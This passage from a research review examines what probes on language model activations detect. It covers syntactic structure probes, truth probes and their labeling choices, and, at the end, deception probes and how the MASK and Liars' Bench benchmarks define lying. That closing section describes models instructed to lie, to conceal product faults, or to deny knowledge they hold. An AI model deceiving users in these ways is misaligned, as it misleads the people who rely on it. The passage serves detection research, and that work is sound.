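Mathematics allows a stricter comparison because its concepts have exact definitions. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, averaged a model's activations over texts about each of 101 mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The vectors reflected how closely two structures are related, but not which one includes the other. The models represent something close to this second relation, since a probe could detect whether a given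 object was an instance of a given structure. A method that relies on similarity is likely to miss a relation that holds in only one direction, because similarity is symmetric.

Gangloff also built vectors from word counts alone in the same texts. They matched the relatedness of the structures at least as well as the activations did, and the activations' match disappeared after he removed what word counts could explain. So even when learned categories agree with human ones, the agreement may come from vocabulary that any summary of the texts would contain. Comparisons with word counts or with an untrained network can test for this. If they don't explain the agreement, it is good evidence that the distinction is prominent in the network's activations for those texts, since no one supplied the labels. Showing that the network uses the distinction would still require a causal test.

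## Testing a probe on distinctions its labels do not contain

Researchers can also test a probe for distinctions its labels don't contain without withholding any of them. They train the probe on one annotation scheme, then test it on sentences that the scheme labels identically. If the probe's output differs systematically between these sentences, the probe can't have learned the difference from the labels, so the activations must contain it. The difference may be trivial, because activations reflect surface cues such as the number of words between two given words. The argument fails if the scheme actually labels the sentences differently, which is harder to rule out than it sounds.

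### Two sentences with the same tree

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied this design to pairs such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". UD gives both sentences the same tree, in which "they" and "annoy" each depend on the main verb and are two links apart. Generative grammar, which Noam Chomsky founded, gives them different trees. In the first sentence, "they" starts out as the subject of "annoy" and moves to the front. In the second, "they" is the subject of "wanted", and "annoy" has a silent subject inside a larger clause. If activations reflect that larger clause, a structural probe should measure a longer distance from "they" to the words inside the clause in the second sentence than in the first.

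Kennedy built 33,120 sentences from six verbs of each kind and measured distances with probes for eight models, including BERT, GPT-2 and two small Qwen models. These are the averages:

| Word pair | Verbs like "wanted" | Verbs like "seemed" |
|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they, to | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they, him | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy, him | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The last pair is a check. Both words are inside the lower clause, so its size shouldn't affect the distance between them.

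The word "to" belongs to the same clause as "annoy", but its distance from "they" differed significantly between the two sentences in only two of the eight models. Kennedy suspects that words with little meaning of their own encode structure differently. Meaning could also explain the other differences, since "they" refers to the people who want something in one sentence, but not to people who "seem" in the same sense in the other. Kennedy accepts that the probe may be responding to this, and argues that syntax and meaning cannot be fully separated. Either way, the labels are an unlikely source of the difference, because the two sentences have the same UD tree and differ in one word.

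Training the probe on UD also avoids having to choose among generative analyses. Generative linguists disagree about many trees, and a probe trained on one analysis might simply learn it.

### Three kinds of clause

In a companion paper, *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations* (2025), Kennedy compared three kinds of question:

- "What did she see him eat?" contains a bare clause, "him eat".
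- "What did she expect him to eat?" contains an infinitival clause, "him to eat".
- "What did she think he ate?" contains a finite clause, "he ate".

Of the three clause types (finite, infinitival and bare), only the finite clause has a tense. In all three questions, "what" is the object of the last verb, and Universal Dependencies (UD) places the two words one link apart. The probe for BERT-large measured clearly longer distances between "what" and the verb in finite clauses than in the other two types, but distances in infinitival clauses were not consistently longer than in bare ones. Distances also grew with the number of words between "what" and the verb.

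Kennedy kept a sentence only if the probe linked "what" to the right verb, which it did in 4,034 of 18,252 cases. This filter may bias the comparison. The probe is most likely to miss the link when it predicts a long distance between the two words, so the filter removes many of the longest distances, possibly more from one kind of clause than from another.

Chen and Chin used the same three kinds of question to study 13 newer models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained a structural probe on every layer, using a UD treebank of English web text, then generated 1,000 triples of questions. The questions in a triple share the lower verb and its subject, except for changes of form such as "him" to "he" and "eat" to "ate".

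Chen and Chin mainly measured the probe's distance between that subject and that verb. They designed the sentences so that the two words were always one link apart, and the parser spaCy found the same distance in all three questions for 98.8% of the triples. Compared with the bare clause, the probe's distance was shorter in finite clauses and longer in infinitival ones. Both changes appeared at most layers of all 13 models. The median change per model ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 for finite clauses and from +0.08 to +0.31 for infinitival ones. These effects are modest, since Chen and Chin put the typical distance in bare clauses at 2 to 3.

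Word distance cannot explain the whole pattern. In the infinitival clause, "to" separates "him" from "eat", which could lengthen the distance. But the subject and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate", so the bare and finite clauses should have the same distance. A simple measure of grammatical complexity cannot explain the pattern either. If more structure meant more distance, the finite clause should never have a shorter distance than the bare one, because it has at least as much structure.

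The shortening appeared with all 20 of Chen and Chin's lower verbs in 11 of the 13 models, and with at least 18 in the other two, so it does not come from a few familiar phrases either. Unexpected wording is also an unlikely cause, because Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a syntactic probe's accuracy depends little on how surprising a word is.

The main verb could also cause this ordering, because verbs of perception, expectation and belief differ in meaning. Chen and Chin therefore ran a control with "expect", one of the few verbs that allow both "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was again longer than the finite one in all 13 models, with a median gap of 0.19 to 0.39, so differences in verb meaning do not explain the ordering.

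But word distance could explain the ordering in this control, since only the infinitival question contains "to". It could not explain the shortening in finite clauses, though that result was less reliable. "Expect" cannot take a bare clause, so Chen and Chin had to use other verbs for the baseline. The finite distance fell below that baseline in only nine of the 13 models, which they attribute to "expect" being a less typical verb for finite clauses.

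### The explanation from phase theory

Chen and Chin explain the reversal with phase theory, a later part of Chomsky's work. The grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases, and once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only its edge. A finite clause is a phase and contains a smaller phase around the verb. The subject is at the edge of the smaller phase. On Chen and Chin's analysis, an infinitival clause has only the smaller phase and a bare clause has neither.

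In the infinitival clause, a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat", which would lengthen the distance between them. The finite clause has that boundary too, but the larger phase contains both words and would shorten the distance.

Phase theory describes steps in a grammar, not activations. Chen and Chin therefore assume that words inside the same completed phase have more similar activations. Their explanation also requires the larger phase to pull words together more strongly than the smaller one pushes them apart. Phase theory does not specify which effect is stronger, so a longer finite distance would also have been compatible with it. The reversal is therefore weaker support for the theory than a successful prediction that could have failed.

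The theory gives a firmer prediction for another distance, the one between "what" and the lower subject. "What" starts beside "eat" and crosses one phase boundary to reach the front of the bare question, two in the infinitival question and three in the finite one. If each boundary adds distance, the distance should be longest in the finite question. It was in all 13 models, with median increases of 0.10 to 0.50 over the bare question. The increase for the infinitival question was weaker and was clear in only ten models.

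### Whether the labels really stayed the same

Universal Dependencies' (UD) own guidelines cast doubt on whether the distance between subject and verb is constant. The *xcomp* guideline gives the example "We expect them to change their minds" and makes "them" the object of "expect", not the subject of "change". The path from "them" to "change" therefore runs through "expect" and has two links. *Specific constructions*, an older UD page on English, treats "you" in "let you get a pet" the same way. In "he ate", the subject depends directly on its verb. By these rules, the distance is two links in the bare and infinitival questions and one in the finite question.

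Chen and Chin checked their sentences with spaCy, which uses a related scheme that they say agrees with UD on the relations that matter here. But the probes learned from the treebank's labels. In the public GitHub discussion *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, the user tzshi (2018) counted 903 cases of this kind in the treebank, in which a verb has both an object and a following *xcomp* complement. Another participant noted that several involved "make" and "let", two of the verbs in Chen and Chin's bare questions. A probe could have learned from such examples that "him" is farther than "he" from the verb that follows.

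Here is what each explanation predicts, compared with the bare question:

| | Subject to verb, finite | Subject to verb, infinitival | "What" to subject, finite | "What" to subject, infinitival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Shorter | Longer | Longer | Longer in most models |
| Word distance | Same | Longer | Same | Same |
| UD guidelines | Shorter | Same | Shorter | Same |
| Phase account | Shorter | Longer | Longer | Longer |

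Word distance and the UD labels would together produce the reversal between subject and verb that Chen and Chin treat as their central result. The longer distance between "what" and the finite subject is better evidence of structure beyond the labels, because the UD guidelines predict a shorter one.

The labels could explain even this result. If the probe mistakes "what" for the object of the main verb, the path from "what" to "him" runs through "see" and has two links, while the path to "he" runs through "think" and "ate" and has three. The labels would then predict a longer distance in the finite clause, which matches the measurements. Such mistakes are plausible because Kennedy's probe failed to link "what" to the right verb in 78% of her sentences. Researchers could test this by measuring only the sentences in which the probe makes the right link. They could also remove sentences like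 "expect them to change" from the treebank, retrain the probes and see whether the reversal remains.

Kennedy's comparisons avoid the problem because her labels appear to be constant. "They" and "annoy" are two links apart with both "seemed" and "wanted", and "what" is one link from its verb in all three kinds of question. However, her models are smaller and older, and one of her two datasets lost most of its sentences.

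### Swapping the main verb's activation

The three questions also differ in wording, and no choice of probe can remove those differences. Only the finite question has the form "he" and a past-tense verb, so a probe might respond to the agreement between them. To hold the wording fixed, Chen and Chin used activation patching, copying an activation from one question into the model's run on another. Any change in the later activations must then come from replacing that activation.

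For example, they ran a model on "What did she think he ate?" and saved the activation of "think" at an early layer. They then ran the model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced the activation of "expect" with the saved one. The words "him to eat" stayed the same, so neither their number nor their form could cause a change in the measured distances.

If the activation of "think" makes the network treat the following words more like a finite clause, the distance from "what" to "him" should rise and the distance from "him" to "eat" should fall. Putting "expect" into the finite question should do the reverse. That makes four predictions per model. The table gives the results for four models, with the predicted sign in each heading:

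| Model | Finite verb into infinitival: "what" to subject (+) | Finite verb into infinitival: subject to verb (−) | Infinitival verb into finite: "what" to subject (−) | Infinitival verb into finite: subject to verb (+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.22 | −0.37 | −0.41 | +0.49 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.28 | −0.15 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.43 | +0.26 | −0.43 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.57 | +0.35 | −0.62 | +0.19 |

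All four signs were as predicted in eight of the 13 models. If each sign were a coin toss, fewer than one model would match all four on average, though the four signs are not really independent. In 11 models, at least one direction of the swap moved both distances as predicted. As a control, Chen and Chin swapped verbs of the same kind, such as "think" for "believe". These swaps mostly had much smaller effects, with no consistent sign.

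Each figure is the largest significant change at any of up to three neighboring layers, which Chen and Chin chose because the original effect was strongest there. A model can therefore count as a success even if the change has the wrong sign at another of those layers.

The five exceptions fall into two groups. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" to the subject changed in the opposite direction from the prediction, whichever way the swap was made. In Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the distance from subject to verb rose instead of falling when a finite verb was swapped into the infinitival question. For Qwen3-4B, Chen and Chin suggest that the original effect may have come from surface cues or length. They have no general explanation for the exceptions. Model size doesn't explain them either, since they include both the smallest and largest Gemma models.

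Patching shows that the main verb's activation influences how the model represents the words that follow, which is good evidence against explanations based only on the wording of the lower clause. But it does not remove the problem with the labels. The activation of "think" probably also indicates that the next noun will be the subject of a new clause, and UD places such a noun closer to its verb, so the subject and verb would move closer together under the labels as well as under phase theory.

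### Phases or finite clauses

Even if the probes did detect structure that UD leaves out, it would not follow that the models have phases. Phases are a linguist's category, as UD's relations are, and Chen and Chin themselves call phase cohesion "one possible account".

A more familiar category, the finite clause, would explain much of the same evidence. If a model treats a finite clause as a unit, the clause's subject and verb should be close together and far from words outside it. This would account for both results on finite clauses, and the extra word "to" could explain the longer distance between subject and verb in infinitival clauses. Kennedy also acknowledges that her probe may be responding to finiteness rather than the full hierarchy of clause sizes.

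The case for phases also depends on a disputed analysis of the bare clause. Chen and Chin assume that "him eat" contains no phase. Kennedy follows linguists who say it contains the smaller phase, the one around the verb. On that view, bare and infinitival clauses have the same phase boundary between subject and verb, so phases do not explain why the infinitival distance is longer. Chen and Chin correctly point out that the ordering of finite and infinitival clauses does not depend on this choice, but finiteness predicts the same ordering.

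Adding a word to the bare clause would help separate the explanations. "What did she see him quietly eat?" has as many words between subject and verb as "What did she expect him to eat?" If the distance were still longer in the infinitival clause, the number of intervening words could not be the reason, and Chen and Chin's version of the phase account would gain some support.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

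Chen and Chin measured how one activation affects others but left open whether the models rely on this structure when they predict words. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) give reason for caution. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, they tested whether models whose activations yield better UD trees also have better grammar. They trained three kinds of tree probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical one, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

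None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. Differences in the structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. When Agarwal and colleagues divided BLiMP's sentence pairs into 13 grammatical topics, they found a significant result only for the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. They doubt even that result. A control probe trained to predict similarity of word meaning, which was supposed to be unrelated to grammar, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

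They also looked at individual sentences, using four difficult sets in which one link in the tree seems essential, such as the link between a subject and the verb that must agree with it. In three of the sets, for most models, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model chose the right sentence in only about 40% to 60% of pairs. That is about what one would expect if the two were unrelated.

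This does not show that the models lack syntax or do not use it. Most of them did well on BLiMP, and a correlation is hard to detect when accuracies are so similar. The probes measured only how closely the activations resemble UD trees. A model could choose the right sentence using distinctions that UD does not include, so its UD score would then be a poor measure of its grammatical knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their study cannot show which structure the models use.

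*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on grammaticality itself and tested 25 models on the same 67 sets. The probes succeeded on anywhere from 13% of the sets, for the smallest Pythia model, to 94%, for Qwen3-14B, and generally did better on larger models. The activations of the best models therefore separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in most of the sets, even though the quality of a model's UD trees poorly predicts which sentences it prefers.

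## What happens to truth probes when the statements are relabeled

Researchers train a truth probe on a model's activations for true and false statements. Linguists disagree about which word is the head of "from the room", but nobody disputes that "Paris is in France" is true, so for simple statements a truth probe depends less on the labelers than a grammar probe does. But researchers also have to decide what to do with negated, fictional and meaningless statements, and these decisions can change what the probe learns. Much of the research on linear truth probes concerns whether the direction they find, known as a truth direction, also works for other kinds of statement.

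### The choices behind a truth label

These examples show how much the labelers have to decide:

| Statement | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| "Paris is not in Australia" | True, but missing from training sets that contain only affirmative statements |
| "Smallville is in Kansas" | True in the Superman comics, but false or neither as a claim about the real world |
| "Staakess is in Marbate" (both names are invented) | False or neither |
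| "Staakess is not in Marbate" | True or neither |

Philosophers have defended both options for the last two. Bertrand Russell held that a statement about something that doesn't exist is false, and that its negation can be true. P. F. Strawson held that such statements are neither true nor false.

Labels can also differ from what a network has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a network that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for classifying it. They therefore define three labels by how much the network's knowledge supports a statement and its negation. A statement is true for the network if its support reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short. Nobody can observe this support directly,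 so in practice they too label statements from reference works.

### Negated statements

Many early truth probes learned from affirmative statements alone. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed on negated versions of the same statements, according to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They separated a general truth direction, which works for both kinds of sentence, from a polarity-dependent one, which gives the right answer for affirmative sentences and the opposite answer for negated ones:

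| Statement | General truth | Polarity-dependent truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

In these examples, the last column is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, so a direction that tracks this column might reflect only the association between city and country. The two columns are identical for affirmative statements, so those statements alone can't distinguish them.

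A probe can learn either of the two directions, depending on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that they ranked nearly every true statement below nearly every false one. From the middle layers onward, the probes also worked well on negated statements.

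The geometry changed in the same way. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The finding of two roughly equal directions therefore seems to hold only at one stage of the network's processing.

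Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures on negation to the networks instead of the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. For the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference.

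This trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-trained version. Some of the failures in smaller models might disappear at a later layer.

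A control with random weights shows that the probes needed a trained network. On statements about animals, the four probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with trained weights. But a trained network also associates cities with countries and animals with their classes, so the control cannot show whether the probes detect truth or these associations.

Even a direction that handles negation can fail on other tasks. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about whether the longer statements were correct, but the first probe's direction captured little of it. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much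 worse on sums with two or three. The longer lists and sums also made the statements longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

The prompt can also change the truth direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones, even though the statements and labels were the same. A researcher who finds a truth direction in one setting therefore can't assume that the network uses it in another.

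### Adding a third label

A probe with two labels has no separate category for a statement about a city that doesn't exist. In principle, the probe could score it near the boundary, but training only separates true statements from false ones and doesn't constrain where other statements fall.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 22,655 statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and others contained names that a program invented by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. They removed invented names that matched real ones in databases, dictionaries or web searches, and labeled all statements with invented names, negated or not, as neither true nor false.

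The researchers trained their two-class probes only on true and false statements. To let the probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, which uses held-out labeled examples to determine which labels are plausible for a given score. If both labels were plausible, or neither was, they counted the statement as neither true nor false. The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false.

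The two three-class probes were much more accurate than the two-class probes. One was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin, trained on each statement's last token. The other, sAwMIL, uses every token because the relevant information may appear before the end of the sentence. It consists of three linear probes, one for each label, and converts their scores into probabilities. The support vector machine did about as well as sAwMIL on the last token, but worse on whole sentences and on topics missing from its training data.

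Part of this advantage comes from the labels, since the three-class probes were trained on invented statements and the two-class probes were not. The comparison shows that a two-class probe can give a confident score to a statement that has no truth value. It is weaker evidence that the networks themselves have a category for "neither", because all the "neither" statements, and no others, contained invented names, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using facts that postdate a model's training data. Such facts could involve familiar names and still be unknown to the model.

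They also argue that truth and falsehood are not opposites in the networks, because the directions for "true" and "false" do not point in exactly opposite ways. But the third label can produce this result on its own. Suppose true statements average (1, 0) in a two-dimensional activation space, false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3), with equal numbers of each. Truth and falsehood then lie at opposite ends of one axis. The simplest probe for "true" takes the average of the true statements and subtracts the average of all the others, and the probe for "false" works the same way:

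- True: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5)
- False: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, −1.5)

These two directions are perpendicular, since their dot product is 1.5 × (−1.5) + (−1.5) × (−1.5) = 0. Each probe had to separate its own group from the invented statements and from the statements with the opposite truth value. The probes in the study were trained with a different method, but they also had to separate each label from the other two.

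### Steering with the truth directions

A causal test can show whether a truth direction affects what a model writes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation of its last token forward or backward along a probe's direction. They then measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. If c is the change for the correct ending and r the change for the random one, the effect is:

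effect = (c₊ − c₋) − (r₊ − r₋)

The plus and minus signs mark forward and backward shifts. If the correct ending changes by +0.3 and −0.3 and the random ending by +0.1 and −0.1, the effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that applies equally to all endings.

To compare models, the researchers divided each effect by the variation their statistical model left unexplained. Across 48 combinations of model and topic, the strongest shifts had an average effect of 0.439 along sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 along the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method, and 0.155 along the difference between the averages of true and false statements.

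These results are evidence that some truth directions influence the model's choice of ending. But they do not show that three labels work better than two, because Bürger and colleagues' method, which uses only true and false statements, did almost as well. The measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that made correct endings less likely could score just as high. The researchers did not steer along the "neither" direction, so the test provides no causal evidence for a third category.

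### Changing the labels while the activations stay fixed

The closest match to the comparison of UD and SUD is a relabeling experiment on 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three topics and added statements from fiction, including words from the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. The researchers first trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled one group of statements as "true", retrained the probe on the same activations, and checked how it classified the original true statements, whose labels had not changed.

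Their main measure is the retraction rate:

retraction rate = true statements that the first probe classified as true and the retrained probe does not / true statements that the first probe classified as true

If the first probe classifies 600 true statements correctly and the retrained one misses 30 of them, the rate is 5%. The researchers also counted expansions, which are true statements that only the retrained probe classifies as true. The expansion rate is their share of the true statements the first probe missed.

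As a control, they labeled random vectors as true. These had the same average and spread as real activations but did not come from any text. The rates below combine the counts for all 21 models:

| Group relabeled as true | Retraction: cities | Retraction: medicines | Retraction: words | Expansion: cities | Expansion: medicines | Expansion: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, modeled on real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 63% | 52% | 60% |
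| Invented, modeled on fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 44% | 23% | 32% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 40% | 37% | 45% |
| Fictional statements true in their story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 32% | 19% | 33% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 14% | 14% | 21% |

The researchers conclude that unfamiliar, invented statements generally disturb a model's beliefs more than familiar fiction does. These probing results clearly support that only for medicines. For cities, familiar fiction disturbs the model's beliefs more, and for words the differences are small.

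### Why some true statements drop out

Any classifier can change its answers when its training labels change, even if the activations represent truth clearly. In the two-dimensional example, the first probe's direction is (1.5, −1.5). Relabeling the invented statements at (0, 3) as "true" moves the average of the true class to (0.5, 1.5) and leaves only false statements in the other class, which then averages (−1, 0). The new direction is (1.5, 1.5), which is 90 degrees from the first.

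Suppose each boundary lies halfway between the two class averages. A real true statement at (0.5, −1) is on the "true" side of the first boundary but not the second, so it counts as a retraction. One at (0, 1) is on the "true" side of only the second, so it counts as an expansion. Neither activation has moved, and the average true statement at (1, 0) is on the "true" side of both boundaries.

The retraction rates are unremarkable compared with those for random vectors, which indicate how much change to expect when the relabeled examples have no meaning. For medicines, random vectors caused as many retractions as invented statements did, and for cities they caused more than twice as many. For words, meaning may have had a small effect at most, since the retraction rate for invented statements modeled on fictional names was 0.9 percentage points higher than for random vectors.

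The expansions are a better sign that the content of the relabeled group matters, because all four groups of statements caused more of them than random vectors did. A likely reason is that these groups resemble true statements the first probe missed, so moving a group across the boundary tends to move some of those statements too. An earlier version of the experiment, with 16 models, supports this for invented statements. In its city data, the average distance from the activations of true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones.

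However, the control is not perfectly matched, because the random vectors made up only a tenth of the dataset, while invented statements made up about a quarter of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's city data. Relabeling more examples can move the boundary farther regardless of what they mean, so the difference in expansions may partly reflect the size of the groups.

### How much depends on the probe

The researchers repeated the experiment with a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. With random vectors labeled as true, its retraction rates were 40% for cities, 54% for medicines and 79% for words. With fictional statements that are true in their story, the rates were 1.6%, 0.1% and 2.7%.

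The researchers attribute the large rates to the probe's reliance on averages rather than to instability in the models. That is reasonable, since random vectors contain no claim that could conflict with a belief. But a low rate from sAwMIL doesn't establish that a model's beliefs are stable either. Both probes used activations from the same models, so the difference between 1.9% and 40% for cities must come from how the probes were trained.

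Results for the same kind of probe also changed between versions of the experiment. In the earlier version, labeling invented statements as true made sAwMIL stop classifying 3,233 of 6,915 true statements about words as true, or 47%, compared with 3.8% for random vectors. The later version has five more models but reports only 522 such cases for invented statements modeled on real names. Adding models cannot lower the count, so other changes to the data or procedure must have. Until someone identifies those changes, neither figure is a reliable measure of how firmly the models represent truth.

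### Retractions and a model's beliefs

A retraction in the probing experiment is a change in the probe. The model processed each statement once, before anyone changed a label, and relabeling would not change its answers. The experiment can show that the probe's truth boundary depends on how researchers label other statements, but it can't show that the model has given up a belief.

The researchers also ran a prompting test, which does change what the model computes. They gave the model a list of statements to treat as true, usually 100 of them, and had it judge another statement. Retraction rates often exceeded 50%, and lists of invented statements were frequently among the most disruptive. The control used true statements about other topics instead of random vectors. These results are more relevant to belief than the probing results because they concern the model's answers, but they don't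 show whether the model revised its view of the facts or simply responded to a strange prompt.

Some retracted statements were debatable from the start. Looking for common themes, the researchers found ambiguous names such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio, and near-synonyms such as "nuance" and "shade". If competent speakers could disagree about a statement, a change in its classification may reflect a borderline case more than an unstable belief.

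In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use sAwMIL's three labels to define belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They measure a belief's stability by probing sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is the belief and x is another statement that the model does not disbelieve. The stability score is the share of these statements x for which the probe's support for P stays above a threshold. Adding x changes the input, so the activations can change too.

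The labels also reflect a choice of scheme, since a conditional whose first part is false is labeled "neither" true nor false, whereas standard textbook logic makes it true. Using "neither" to mean suspended belief also depends on whether the probe has learned more than how to recognize invented names.

The stability score, unlike a retraction rate from relabeling alone, has some connection to behavior. Dies and colleagues repeatedly challenged models in conversation about beliefs that the probe supported to a similar degree. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. Different models also tended to have unusually high or low stability on the same statements, but Dies and colleagues warn that the statements themselves or the shared probing method could cause this agreement.

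## Deception probes trained on different types of deception

Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends, not only on whether it is true. Researchers cannot directly observe a language model's beliefs or intentions, so many instruct the model to be dishonest and use the instruction as the label. The resulting probes perform very differently depending on the kind of dishonesty the instruction describes. This may be because models represent several kinds of deception, or only because different instructions affect the activations differently.

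### What the training labels record

The best-known version of this method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training example consists of an instruction and a factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The instruction tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and each sentence is used with both instructions. The researchers insert the sentence as if the model had written it, and train a linear probe to predict which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe sees activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the sentence true or false.

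The label "deceptive" therefore means that the dishonest instruction was in the prompt. The model doesn't lie in any of these examples, because the words are the same under both labels. It may still be preparing to lie, for instance by expecting "smallest" to come next. But the label also coincides with playing a dishonest character and, when the inserted sentence is true, with a reply that disobeys the instruction. Because of this aliasing, the training data alone cannot show which of these the probe detects.

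The original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in some realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code did not set the probe's alarm threshold as the original paper described. When they corrected the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play replies, down from 96%.

### How benchmarks define a lie

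To test a probe, researchers need both deceptive and non-deceptive replies from the model itself. Many of these come from two benchmarks, MASK and Liars' Bench, which define a lie differently.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as stating something other than what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. They first pressure the model to make a false statement about a fact, for example by having it act as a company's spokesperson. Then they ask it about the same fact neutrally, several times in different ways. If its neutral answers are consistent and its statement under pressure contradicts them, they count the statement as a lie. They do not check intent for each reply, but try to write situations in which a false reply could plausibly mislead someone. They leave out omissions and obvious role-play, and do not count evasive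 answers as lies.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) does not require intent for a statement to be a lie. Its definition, as quoted in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), is that an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". Von Klinski and colleagues use a stricter standard for role-play. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if a user asked for the character. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and includes concealment.

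Taken literally, these definitions give different labels to the same replies:

| Reply | MASK | Liars' Bench | *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* | Von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales assistant hides a fault by mentioning only true strengths | Not a lie | Not a lie | Deception | Not a lie |
| A model playing a flat-earther at the user's request calls the Earth flat | Not a lie | A lie if the model still believes the Earth is round | Not deception | A lie |
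| A model knowingly gives a wrong answer, then immediately admits it is wrong | Not a lie | A lie | Not deception | A lie |

Definitions of lying also differ on where the model must hold the contradictory belief. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know its statement is false in the same conversation. They report that Liars' Bench accepts a contradictory belief held in any context. A model that has learned to deny knowing a user's gender might use that knowledge when translating a sentence, yet deny having it automatically. Only the Liars' Bench rule would clearly count that denial as a lie.

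### How much the instruction matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, varying the pair of instructions, the set of factual sentences, the layer and the choice of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC was associated with each.

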